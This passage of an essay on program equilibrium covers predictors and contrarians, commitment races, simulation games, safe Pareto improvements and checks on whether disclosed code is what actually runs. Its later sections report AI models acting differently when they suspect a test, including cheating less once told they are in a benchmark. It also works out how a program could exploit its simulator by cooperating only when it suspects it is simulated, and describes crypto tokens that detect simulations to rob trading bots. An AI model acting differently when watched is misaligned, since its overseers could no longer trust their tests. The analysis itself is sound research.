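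So for every predictor there is some contrarian that defeats it, and for every contrarian with a time limit there is some predictor that gets it right. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims but deny that one person or program could defeat every possible predictor. A contrarian with no time limit could wait for the predictor to finish, but the predictor could have no limit either, and then each would wait for the other forever.

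This reply seems right, but Scriven's argument still has some force. Understanding the contrarian's code better doesn't help a predictor answer sooner, because the contrarian could run any faster method as well. The outcome therefore depends on computing time. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes what a predictor can do when it doesn't have enough. It can fail to answer, as a proof search does, or answer at random, as a theoretical device called a reflective oracle does when no consistent answer exists.

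How often this matters depends on what the players want. In rock-paper-scissors, both players want to be unpredictable, so each has a reason to submit a contrarian. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player usually gains when a program like DUPOC can predict that the player's own program will cooperate.

### Best responses that no program can play

A player who knows the opponent's program completely may be unable to write the best reply. Economists first studied this question for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Tit for tat needs only two states, one for each move the opponent might have made last. For every automaton in a repeated game, some other automaton plays a best response. But Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, note that finding that automaton may take a more powerful kind of program. They asked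 whether the difficulty disappears once players can use any program.

Zame and Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best response that any program can play. This holds even though the players discount the future, valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones.

A quiz shows how this can happen. Alice and Bob use a fixed list of all possible programs. In round *n*, Bob's program prompts Alice for a 0 or a 1. From then on, it runs the *n*th program on the list for one more step each round. If that program ever prints Alice's answer, Bob's program fines her. Bob's program is ordinary and only a few lines long.

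Alice's best response is to avoid every fine. A list of answers that does this exists, since for each program she can give the answer it doesn't print. But no program can produce such a list. If Alice had a program that did, someone could write a contrarian program that finds its own number *n* on the list of programs, works out what Alice's program will answer in round *n*, and prints that answer. Alice's program would then be fined in that round. Alice can't outlast the contrarian program because Bob's program will wait forever.

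The problem matters little in practice when players discount the future. Alice can work out good replies for the first thousand rounds and ignore the rest, because fines in the distant future hardly affect her total. She can get as close as she likes to the best possible payoff without reaching it. This doesn't work for players who care only about their long-run average, since no finite number of rounds affects it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) shows exactly which games have the problem in that case.

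### When the better predictor loses

Suppose both players have all the computing time they need. In the game of chicken, reading the other player's program can still be a disadvantage. With Hutter's payoffs, each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does, while a lone swerver gets 0 and the other driver 40. Bob might submit a program that predicts Alice's move and plays the best response:

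```
def Responder(opp):
    if opp(Responder) == STRAIGHT:
        return SWERVE
    return STRAIGHT
```

Alice submits a program called Straight, which ignores its input and always goes straight. Bob's program, Responder, predicts this and swerves, so Alice gets 40 and Bob gets 0. Bob has no better reply to Straight, because going straight too would give him −30. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium in which the whole payoff goes to Alice, whose program makes no predictions.

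Bob could be less obliging. Matcher, a version of DUPOC for this game, swerves only if it can prove that the opponent will swerve.

| Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Responder | 40 | 0 |
| Straight | Straight | −30 | −30 |
| Straight | Matcher | −30 | −30 |
| Matcher | Matcher | 30 | 30 |

Two copies of Matcher with a long enough search both swerve, and they form an equilibrium. Nobody can get 40 points against Matcher, because it never swerves for a driver who goes straight. If Alice expects Bob to submit Matcher, she has no reason to submit Straight. But if she has already settled on Straight, Bob gets 30 fewer points with Matcher than with Responder. Each driver wants the other to take their program into account when choosing.

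### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push agents to bind themselves too early. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to be worse, even if the other side made the threat to exploit that agent. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. In a game of chicken between two such agents, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels before looking at each other, they crash.

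An agent moves "first" here if the other agent takes its commitment as fixed when deciding what to do. The commitment doesn't have to come earlier in time. Two players in a program game submit their programs without seeing each other's, so neither really moves first in the usual sense. An agent that thinks for longer learns more about what others have committed to and may then give in to them, which is a reason to stop thinking and commit.

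One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the crash and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they might have to commit before they have thought it through, since any agent that waits risks having to adapt to the others. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. But people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to make an irreversible commitment.

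A more promising reply is that agents don't have to give in. Straight gains nothing against Matcher, so a player who expects to meet Matcher has no reason to race. Kokotajlo's argument covers only agents that judge actions purely by their consequences, and Matcher behaves differently. But an agent that resists unfair demands needs a standard of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different formulas from bargaining theory to decide how much an agent may reasonably demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

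*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about what advanced AI systems could work out for themselves, but it accepts that firm commitments alone are not enough, since each side could commit to a severe threat before looking at what the other has done. Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is. The case for it rests on simple games and imagined examples, which show that a race is possible but not how often capable agents would enter one.

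### An agent that simulates its predictor

An agent can end up with less money by predicting the other side, even when the other side isn't trying to win anything. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Agents that reliably take only the second box leave with $1,000,000, while agents that reliably take both leave with $1,000.

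Suppose the agent is a program with enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It finds out whether the second box is full before it chooses. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the second, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. A program that always takes only the second box, without simulating anything, would have earned $999,000 more.

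*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two formal versions of the problem, one of which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. In both, the agent looks for proofs about what it will earn from each action, starting with the highest amount, and acts on the first proof it finds. Of the agent and the predictor, one can search for longer and the other has stronger axioms.

- **The agent has the stronger axioms.** The predictor searches through every proof in Peano Arithmetic. The agent can't follow such a long search, but its axioms, the standard ones for set theory, prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. This lets it prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes only that box. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.
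- **The predictor has the stronger axioms.** Now the predictor's search is limited, and the agent can trace it step by step and learn the result. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, so the agent can't prove that the prediction depends on its own choice. It treats the contents of the box as settled, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

In each version, the agent and the predictor can in some sense work out what the other will do. The agent earns more when it reasons about why the prediction will be right than when it calculates what the prediction is. A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes may be reasonable in the second version, because the agent has no proof that the predictor's reasoning can be trusted. Even if that is so, the agent would still do better with less computing power.

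A program that reasons about its own code can also go wrong when no predictor is involved. *Decision Theories* gives the example of a program that earns $1 for choosing *a* and $10 for choosing *b*. It tries to prove what each choice would earn, then picks the better one. Suppose it first proves that it will choose *a*. The statement "if it chooses *b*, it earns nothing" then counts as true because its first half is false. The program concludes that *a* is better and chooses it, so everything it proved was correct. According to the post, a game with suitably malicious code can trick even a well-designed program this way.

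### Paying to simulate the other player

A designer may want to know in advance whether the ability to simulate will help. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has an amount deducted from its payoff for doing so. The other player can't tell whether it is being simulated.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank.

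If Alice can spend $7,000 to test the system in a simulation and learn what it will do, there is a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats only 7% of the time. Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The original equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without testing, remains.

Each side's percentage leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If Alice always paid for the test, Bobble would never cheat, and the test would be a waste of money. If she tested less often than five times in six, Bobble would do better by always cheating. A cheaper test would therefore make Bobble cheat less, but it wouldn't make Alice test more. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time.

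Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an action first. Then, except in certain games with ties, simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both if it takes few enough resources. This covers cases where the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other.

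In other games, simulation can hurt the player who uses it:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice: down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by choosing left whatever Alice does, so Alice chooses down and gets 2, while Bob gets 1. Suppose Alice can simulate Bob for free. If she does, and responds as well as she can, Bob can choose right, knowing that she will choose up. Alice then gets 1 and Bob gets 2. The old equilibrium still exists, but it would disappear if someone paid Alice to simulate. In chicken, paying Alice to simulate Bob also removes the equilibrium that favours her, because it makes her Responder.

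Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100 points. Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she has no reason to guess and Bob can safely accept. If Alice can easily simulate Bob choosing his password, she can steal his money. Bob expects this and turns down the business, so neither earns anything.

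The password example depends on the strong assumption that a simulation reveals the exact outcome of any random choice the other player makes. If Bob picks his password at random and the simulated Bob draws different random numbers, Alice learns nothing useful. The results would also need revising if simulations were unreliable or both players could run them. Kovařík and colleagues recommend checking whether simulation helps in a particular game before introducing it. This is computationally hard in general, but when simulating reduces a player's payoff only slightly, all the equilibria are easy to find in games without ties or other special coincidences between payoffs.

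### Too many equilibria

Even when reading each other's programs makes good outcomes possible, the players still have to settle on one. Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't determine which, since it allows equal and very unequal divisions of the gains as well as mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose a program from an equilibrium that slightly favours that player. The two programs then belong to different equilibria and may together produce a result that neither player wanted.

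*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen between programs that read each other perfectly. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of three possible times. The first is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third 1 to each. If their programs choose different times, they don't meet and both get 0.

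Alice thinks Bob will probably submit a program that chooses Slot 2 unless it reads the exact text "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. This would be sensible for Bob, since it gets him his favourite slot against a flexible program and avoids a clash with an inflexible one. Alice's best reply is to submit "always Slot 1". Bob reasons about Alice in the same way and submits "always Slot 2". Both programs can detect the clash, but neither has instructions for avoiding it.

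A delay in checking commitments has a similar effect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after making its own. They could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but an opponent that knew of the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

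### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way for players to limit the damage without first agreeing on what is fair, called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Neither gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the destruction of a war.

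DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs. Each player writes a default program, which bargains as hard as the player likes, and wraps it in a second program that can renegotiate. When two of these wrapped programs meet, each does the following:

1. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. If some other outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the other, look up which improvement each program proposes.
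3. If both propose the same improvement, play it. Otherwise, play the default.

The default program plays as usual against any other kind of program. In the scheduling game, "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" would clash, but if both wrapped programs propose the third time as a replacement, the players meet and get 1 each instead of 0. If players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each expects to do at least as well with a wrapped program as without one.

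The players still have to propose the same improvement. Alice would rather replace the clash with the first time and Bob with the second, so they could disagree again over which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on the set that the other program accepts. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The players need to agree on this rule, but they have no reason to disagree about it, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule.

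This guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome (one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse). In the scheduling game, the first and second times are efficient, and each player gets 1 from the time they like less. Suppose Alice accepts all improvements that give Bob exactly 1. Bob could have had that much by giving in to her completely, so her offer gives him no new reason to hold out. If Bob makes the corresponding offer, both players accept the outcome that gives each of them 1. In chicken, the same guarantee would replace a crash worth -30 to each driver with an outcome worth at least 0 to each.

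The players may get no more than this minimum. The result also assumes that players are certain nobody will become more demanding in response to the extra offers. Each program must also be able to recognise the other as one that renegotiates, which DiGiovanni and colleagues assume it can do by checking whether the other's code follows a fixed template. This test is less strict than CliqueBot's because the default programs may differ, but it still requires a shared format.

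A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, meant for agents that may face threats. The agent adopts an additional goal that matters little to anyone else, and becomes as willing to give in to threats against this goal as to threats against what it originally cared about. If threats against the new goal are easier to carry out, an opponent will prefer to make those. The opponent can demand as much as before, and the agent is as likely to give in, but the threat does less harm if the opponent carries it out.

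It is less clear that agents would agree to such arrangements. If conflict becomes less harmful, a player may risk making higher demands, much as a driver with good insurance may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to reject a safe Pareto improvement unless they are confident that it won't encourage higher demands, but how they could check remains an open question. The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has a reason to keep its demands modest, because it will suffer if someone threatens that goal. If it fixes its demands first, it has no such reason, and its opponent may refuse the arrangement.

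## Whether the disclosed code is what acts

Every result so far has assumed that the program Alice reads is the one that plays, and that it receives the inputs she expects. In a tournament, the organiser ensures both by collecting the programs and running them. Elsewhere, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, giving each program its opponent's exact program is "a strong descriptive assumption". Bob could send Alice the code of DUPOC, wait for her to confirm that it will cooperate with her program, and then defect by hand. If he can make this switch without Alice noticing, he earns 5 instead of 3. Alice can foresee this, so both players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

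### Showing which program is running

The easiest thing for Bob to publish is a hash of his program, which is a short string computed from a file of any size. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so if Bob publishes the hash before the game and the program later, Alice can hash the program herself and check that he hasn't changed it in between. Hashing is fast even for a very large neural network. At two gigabytes a second, a computer can hash a terabyte of weights in about eight minutes. But a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show which program Bob runs, so he can publish the hash of DUPOC and run DefectBot.

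Secure hardware gets closer to what Alice needs. Some processors, including recent ones for AI, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash, using a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. The program runs at close to its normal speed, so the method is practical for large models. But Alice has to trust the manufacturer, and she has to trust that Bob, who may own the machine, hasn't extracted the key. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections.

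With a cryptographic proof of inference, Alice doesn't have to trust a chip. Bob publishes a hash of his weights, runs the model, and produces a short proof that these weights turn this input into this output. Alice can check the proof quickly, and Bob can keep the weights secret, which is useful if someone Alice trusts has already examined them. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the network, because Bob has to express the network's calculations as a huge system of equations and prove that they all hold. A language model repeats its calculation for every word or part of a word it writes, so an agent that reasons at length before it acts would need the most computing power for its proofs.

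None of these methods forces Bob to do what the program outputs. He could prove that his program printed C and then defect. Preventing this requires the output itself to be the move, for instance because Bob has given the program control of the money.

If Alice has the weights, she also has an easier option. She can run the disclosed model on the inputs to some of Bob's past decisions and compare its outputs with what he decided. A mismatch can mean that Bob used something else, but in practice mismatches often occur even when he used the disclosed model.

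### Inputs that nobody disclosed

The weights of a language model only partly determine what an AI agent built on it does. The agent's actions also depend on its instructions, its memory of earlier events, and tools such as web search, whose results change from day to day. The cooperative and deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, so someone who knew only the weights could not have told them apart.

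Chance also affects what a language model writes. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same model with the same prompt should always write the same text.

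The disclosed code is often not what acts. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed that a language model's usual calculation contains hardly any additions whose order depends on which of the processor's parallel units finishes first. The unpredictable timing of these units is therefore not the main reason the order varies, although many engineers had thought it was.

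The main cause, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and so how it rounds them. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

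So if Bob's agent runs on a commercial service, its decision depends partly on how many strangers are using the service at that moment. Neither player can see or control this number. It probably makes no difference if the model is very likely to cooperate, but it could change the decision if the model is about equally likely to cooperate or defect. A program game is defined as one in which the two programs together determine the actions, so this case doesn't meet the definition.

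The lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant parts of the software to split the sums the same way for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 outputs were identical. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has adopted the method. According to Morph, full determinism adds about 34% to running time. That slowdown is large for a chat service but modest for a player who wants to be predictable. Full determinism also makes Alice's check by re-running useful, because an honest Bob's outputs should match hers exactly if she has all his other inputs and any random numbers the software used.

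### Contracts that execute as published

Smart contracts come close to satisfying both assumptions. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, a contract can hold money and pay it out when someone sends it a transaction. Thousands of computers run the same code on the same inputs and reject any result that differs from their own, so the published code is the code that runs. Its output is also the action, since the money moves as soon as the network accepts the transaction.

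This guarantee is expensive because many computers repeat every step, and users pay a fee, called gas, for each step. No contract could run a large language model this way, although a contract can check a signature or a short proof about a calculation done elsewhere. The fees also give programmers a reason to take risky shortcuts. Zellic's *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch* describes a trading bot whose contract saved gas by letting callers specify which point in the code to jump to. An outsider could jump past the check that the caller was the owner and take the contract's tokens. The contract ran exactly as written, but its programmer presumably hadn't noticed that the code allowed this.

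An agent can therefore know which code will run and still fail to predict what it will do. The trader Nathan Worsley demonstrated this in March 2021, when he set a trap for bots that make "sandwich" trades. Such a bot watches for someone about to buy a token. It buys first, which raises the price, lets the other person buy at the higher price, and then sells at a profit.

According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), Worsley created a token called Salmonella that treated its owner differently from everyone else. Its rule for transfers amounted to this:

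```
def transfer(trader, amount):
    write_to_log(trader, amount)
    if trader == OWNER:
        deliver(trader, amount)
    else:
        deliver(trader, amount / 10)
```

Worsley set up a market where people could exchange Salmonella for ether, Ethereum's currency, and placed conspicuous orders there as bait. If a bot saw one of these orders and rushed to buy 1,000 tokens first, the log recorded a delivery of 1,000, but only 100 arrived. The bot then failed to resell them, and its ether stayed in Worsley's market. Bots belonging to Ethermine, a group of Ethereum miners, fell for this and for a second token called Listeria. Worsley made about 130 ether, worth some $250,000, after a few hours' work.

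The trap's code was on the blockchain for anyone to read, but the bots relied on what tokens normally do and on the token's own log. In Dennett's terms, they took the design stance towards the token, as its designer wanted them to.

### Code that recognises a simulation

Running the token's code before trading would have exposed Salmonella. Zellic reports that modern bots simulate the whole trade on a copy of the blockchain and go ahead only if it makes a profit. Many also promise to pay whoever assembles the next block of transactions, but only if the trade succeeds. An unprofitable trade then offers no payment, so nobody has a reason to include it.

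A token can get around both precautions if its code can detect whether it is running on the copy or the real blockchain. Zellic describes a version that checks who is assembling the current block. It delivers the full amount in the simulation, so the trade looks profitable, but only a fraction on the real blockchain. The token itself then pays the block's assembler, so the victim's purchase still goes through.

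The same trick works on people. Many digital wallets simulate a transaction and show the user the expected result before asking for approval. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* calls code that detects this a "red pill", after the film *The Matrix*. One of Zengo's examples uses an instruction that returns the address of the current block's miner. A simulation has no miner, so some wallets simply filled in zero. Zengo wrote a contract that tested for the zero:

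- In the simulation, the user sent about 10 cents and got back about $30.
- On the real blockchain, the user sent 10 cents and got nothing.

Almost every simulator that Zengo inspected was vulnerable to some version of this. The companies fixed the problem by supplying realistic values, such as the address of the previous block's miner. Until then, users would have been safer without a simulation, because the false result made the offer attractive.

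The contracts in these examples are deterministic, so they can act differently in two runs only if some input differs. The token checks who is assembling the block, and Zengo's contract checks the miner's address. Detecting a simulation is therefore another case of a missing input, and a simulator with the exact code can still get the wrong answer if it leaves out one detail that the code checks.

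Code can act differently in a simulation and in the real transaction without detecting the simulation, because the data it reads can change in between. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes websites that offer a small payment in ether. The wallet's simulation correctly shows the payment. Before the user's transaction goes through, the attackers change the data stored in the contract, and the same code then empties the wallet. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* reports that one such theft took 143.45 ether, about $460,000.

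A simulation can also stop too early. In June 2026, one of the best-known sandwich bots, jaredfromsubway, lost about $7.5 million. According to CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, the attacker built fake markets that seemed to offer profitable trades. To trade there, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its tokens, and it didn't cancel the unused part afterwards. The attacker later activated the contracts and used it to take the bot's reserves. Checking whether each trade made money would not have revealed the attack, because the loss came after the trade.

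Reading the code can reveal behavior that a simulation misses, because a simulation follows only one path through a program. A reader can see that the program branches on the miner's address and check what the other branch does. A proof that a contract pays out whatever the miner's address is would also hold on the real blockchain. Such proofs aren't always available, and the problem is harder for neural networks, since nobody can point to the line that tests for a simulation.

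### Models that suspect a test

Language models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, published results on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and if it did so in every setting, it would not be detecting tests. Prediction depends on how much the model's suspicions differ between tests and real use, and on whether they change what it does.

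In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

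All six models did worse when they suspected a test, respecting warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often than in real use. What they thought the test was for seems to explain the drop. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

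Hsu and Arnesen then tested experimentally whether these beliefs caused the difference. Telling the models that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them the right purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is fairly good evidence that what the models think the purpose is matters more than whether they suspect a test, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

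*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which merely telling a newer model that it was in a benchmark changed its behaviour. The task gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, so it is weak evidence about models in general, but it suggests that a result for one generation may not hold for the next.

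If Alice predicts Bob's model by running a copy, her prediction may therefore be wrong in either direction. In OpenAI's test, she would have expected too little respect for warnings. With Fable 5.2, she might expect too much honesty. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says its models' more frequent suspicions of being tested make their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic has also looked for signs of such suspicion inside Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that these signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic didn't report whether the choices got better or worse.

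A calculation shows how accurate such suspicions would have to be before a player could exploit them. Suppose Alice submits Copycat, which runs Bob's program once and copies its action. Bob's program cooperates when it suspects a simulation and otherwise defects. It suspects one with probability *t* when Alice runs it and with probability *f* when it is really playing. Bob's average payoff is

3*tf* + (1 − *f*)(1 + 4*t*).

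The first term covers the cases where both cooperate. The second covers those where Bob defects, which earns him 1 plus another 4 if Alice cooperates.

| Suspects when simulated (*t*) | Suspects when really playing (*f*) | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 57.0% | 23.5% | 2.91 |
| 83.7% | 4.6% | 4.26 |
| 100% | 0% | 5.00 |

The middle rows combine the ends of OpenAI's ranges, which may come from different models. Bob would do slightly better by always cooperating with the less accurate combination, but with the more accurate one he gains a lot by cooperating only when he is suspicious. The models in the study weren't trying to exploit anyone, so the table shows only how useful such suspicions could be to a player who was trying to exploit others.

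Alice can respond by making her simulations more realistic. OpenAI does this by starting from real conversations with the identifying details removed and using another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that an inconsistency in those responses can reveal the simulation, and that newer models may recognise a simulation that earlier ones did not. OpenAI therefore checks its predictions against behaviour in real use. The test of respect for warnings was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in it also tended to do better in practice. Such a comparison is more useful for choosing between models than for predicting one action, as Alice has to do.

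However, she only needs Bob's program to be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. If *t* and *f* are equal, the formula becomes 1 + 3*t* − *t*², which is highest when *t* is 1, so Bob does best by always cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a financial regulator could use this kind of uncertainty by placing copies of trading agents in a simulated market and fining them real money for using a harmful strategy that is hard to detect in the real market. An agent that might be in the simulation then has a reason to avoid the strategy in both markets.

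The strength of that reason depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that it is being simulated, and there is no agreed way to calculate this. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, simulates Bob's agent once before the agent acts for real. When the agent is about to act, one view is that the chance of tails is still one half, since the agent always expected to find itself about to act at some point. Another view is that the chance is one third, because heads produces two such moments and tails only one. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the two views tend to lead to the same good decisions when each is paired with a suitable decision theory. The one-third view fits causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects matter, and the one-half view fits evidential decision theory, in which it also matters what the action reveals about the choices of other copies.

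## Acting on partial information about a program

Agents often know something about each other without having each other's code, for instance from black-box access or a shared developer. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief as input, meaning a list of the programs it could be facing and the probability of each.

A transparency map takes the program Bob submits and determines which belief about it Alice's program receives. If that belief always assigns probability 1 to the program Bob submitted, Alice's program has full access to his source code. If the belief is the same whatever Bob submits, her program gets no information about his.

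### Cooperating when the odds are good enough

A program that knows its opponent can be turned into one that acts on a belief about which opponent it faces. The new program works out what the original would do against each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those the original would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that Duclaux and colleagues call caution.

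Suppose the rules allow only three programs: DUPOC, CooperateBot and DefectBot. DUPOC would cooperate with its copy and with CooperateBot. If Alice submits DUPOC, a transparency map might work like this:

| Bob submits | Belief in DUPOC | Belief in CooperateBot | Belief in DefectBot | Total for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| CooperateBot | 20% | 70% | 10% | 90% |
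| DefectBot | 15% | 15% | 70% | 30% |

If both players submit DUPOC with a caution of 0.8 and the same map applies to both, each program's total is 90%, so both cooperate and get 3. If Bob switches to DefectBot, the total for Alice's program drops to 30%, so her program defects and Bob gets 1. Switching to CooperateBot would leave him with 3. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

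The level of caution that works depends on the map. At 0.3 or below, Alice's program would also cooperate with DefectBot, and Bob could get 5 points. Above 0.9, two copies of DUPOC would defect against each other. A less informative map brings the totals of 90% and 30% closer together, which narrows the range of caution that works. With no information at all, the totals are equal, and no level of caution can be used to distinguish a cooperator from a defector.

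DUPOC also loses its guarantee against exploitation. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the programs on its list, and the real opponent may be one to which it gave a low probability. The proofs also describe what each candidate would do if it knew exactly which program it was facing, whereas the real opponent has only a belief about that.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

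Some information does not help support cooperation, however much of it there is. Duclaux and colleagues prove this using undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might receive, they can substitute a program that looks the same to the other player and takes any action they like.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) lead to the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

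To prove this, suppose Alice's and Bob's programs form an equilibrium, but Alice could do better against Bob's action by playing a different one. She can submit a program that plays the better action but looks the same to Bob's program. His program then receives the same belief as before and takes the same action, so Alice gains, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Alice's action must therefore be a best response to Bob's, and by the same argument his must be a best response to hers, so the two actions form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, programs can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by ignoring their input, as they can with full source access.

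In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetectably, no matter how well that player can read the other's code. If Alice can deviate without Bob detecting it, her action must be a best response to his, so she defects. Bob would then get 0 by cooperating, while a program that always defects guarantees him at least 1, so he defects too.

Partial information about a program is safe to act on only if it would change when the program's behaviour does. Suppose Alice learns which company made Bob's program. If the company can ship both a cooperative and an uncooperative version, she can't safely act on the name. The test for an "a" in the fifth position of a program's code failed for the same reason, since a defector could pass it too.

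Black-box testing, where Alice sees only a program's answers to her test inputs, has the same weakness. Bob can submit a program that gives the right answers on every test input and defects on all others. Running more tests doesn't help if the program can distinguish the real game from the tests. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about evaluation awareness.

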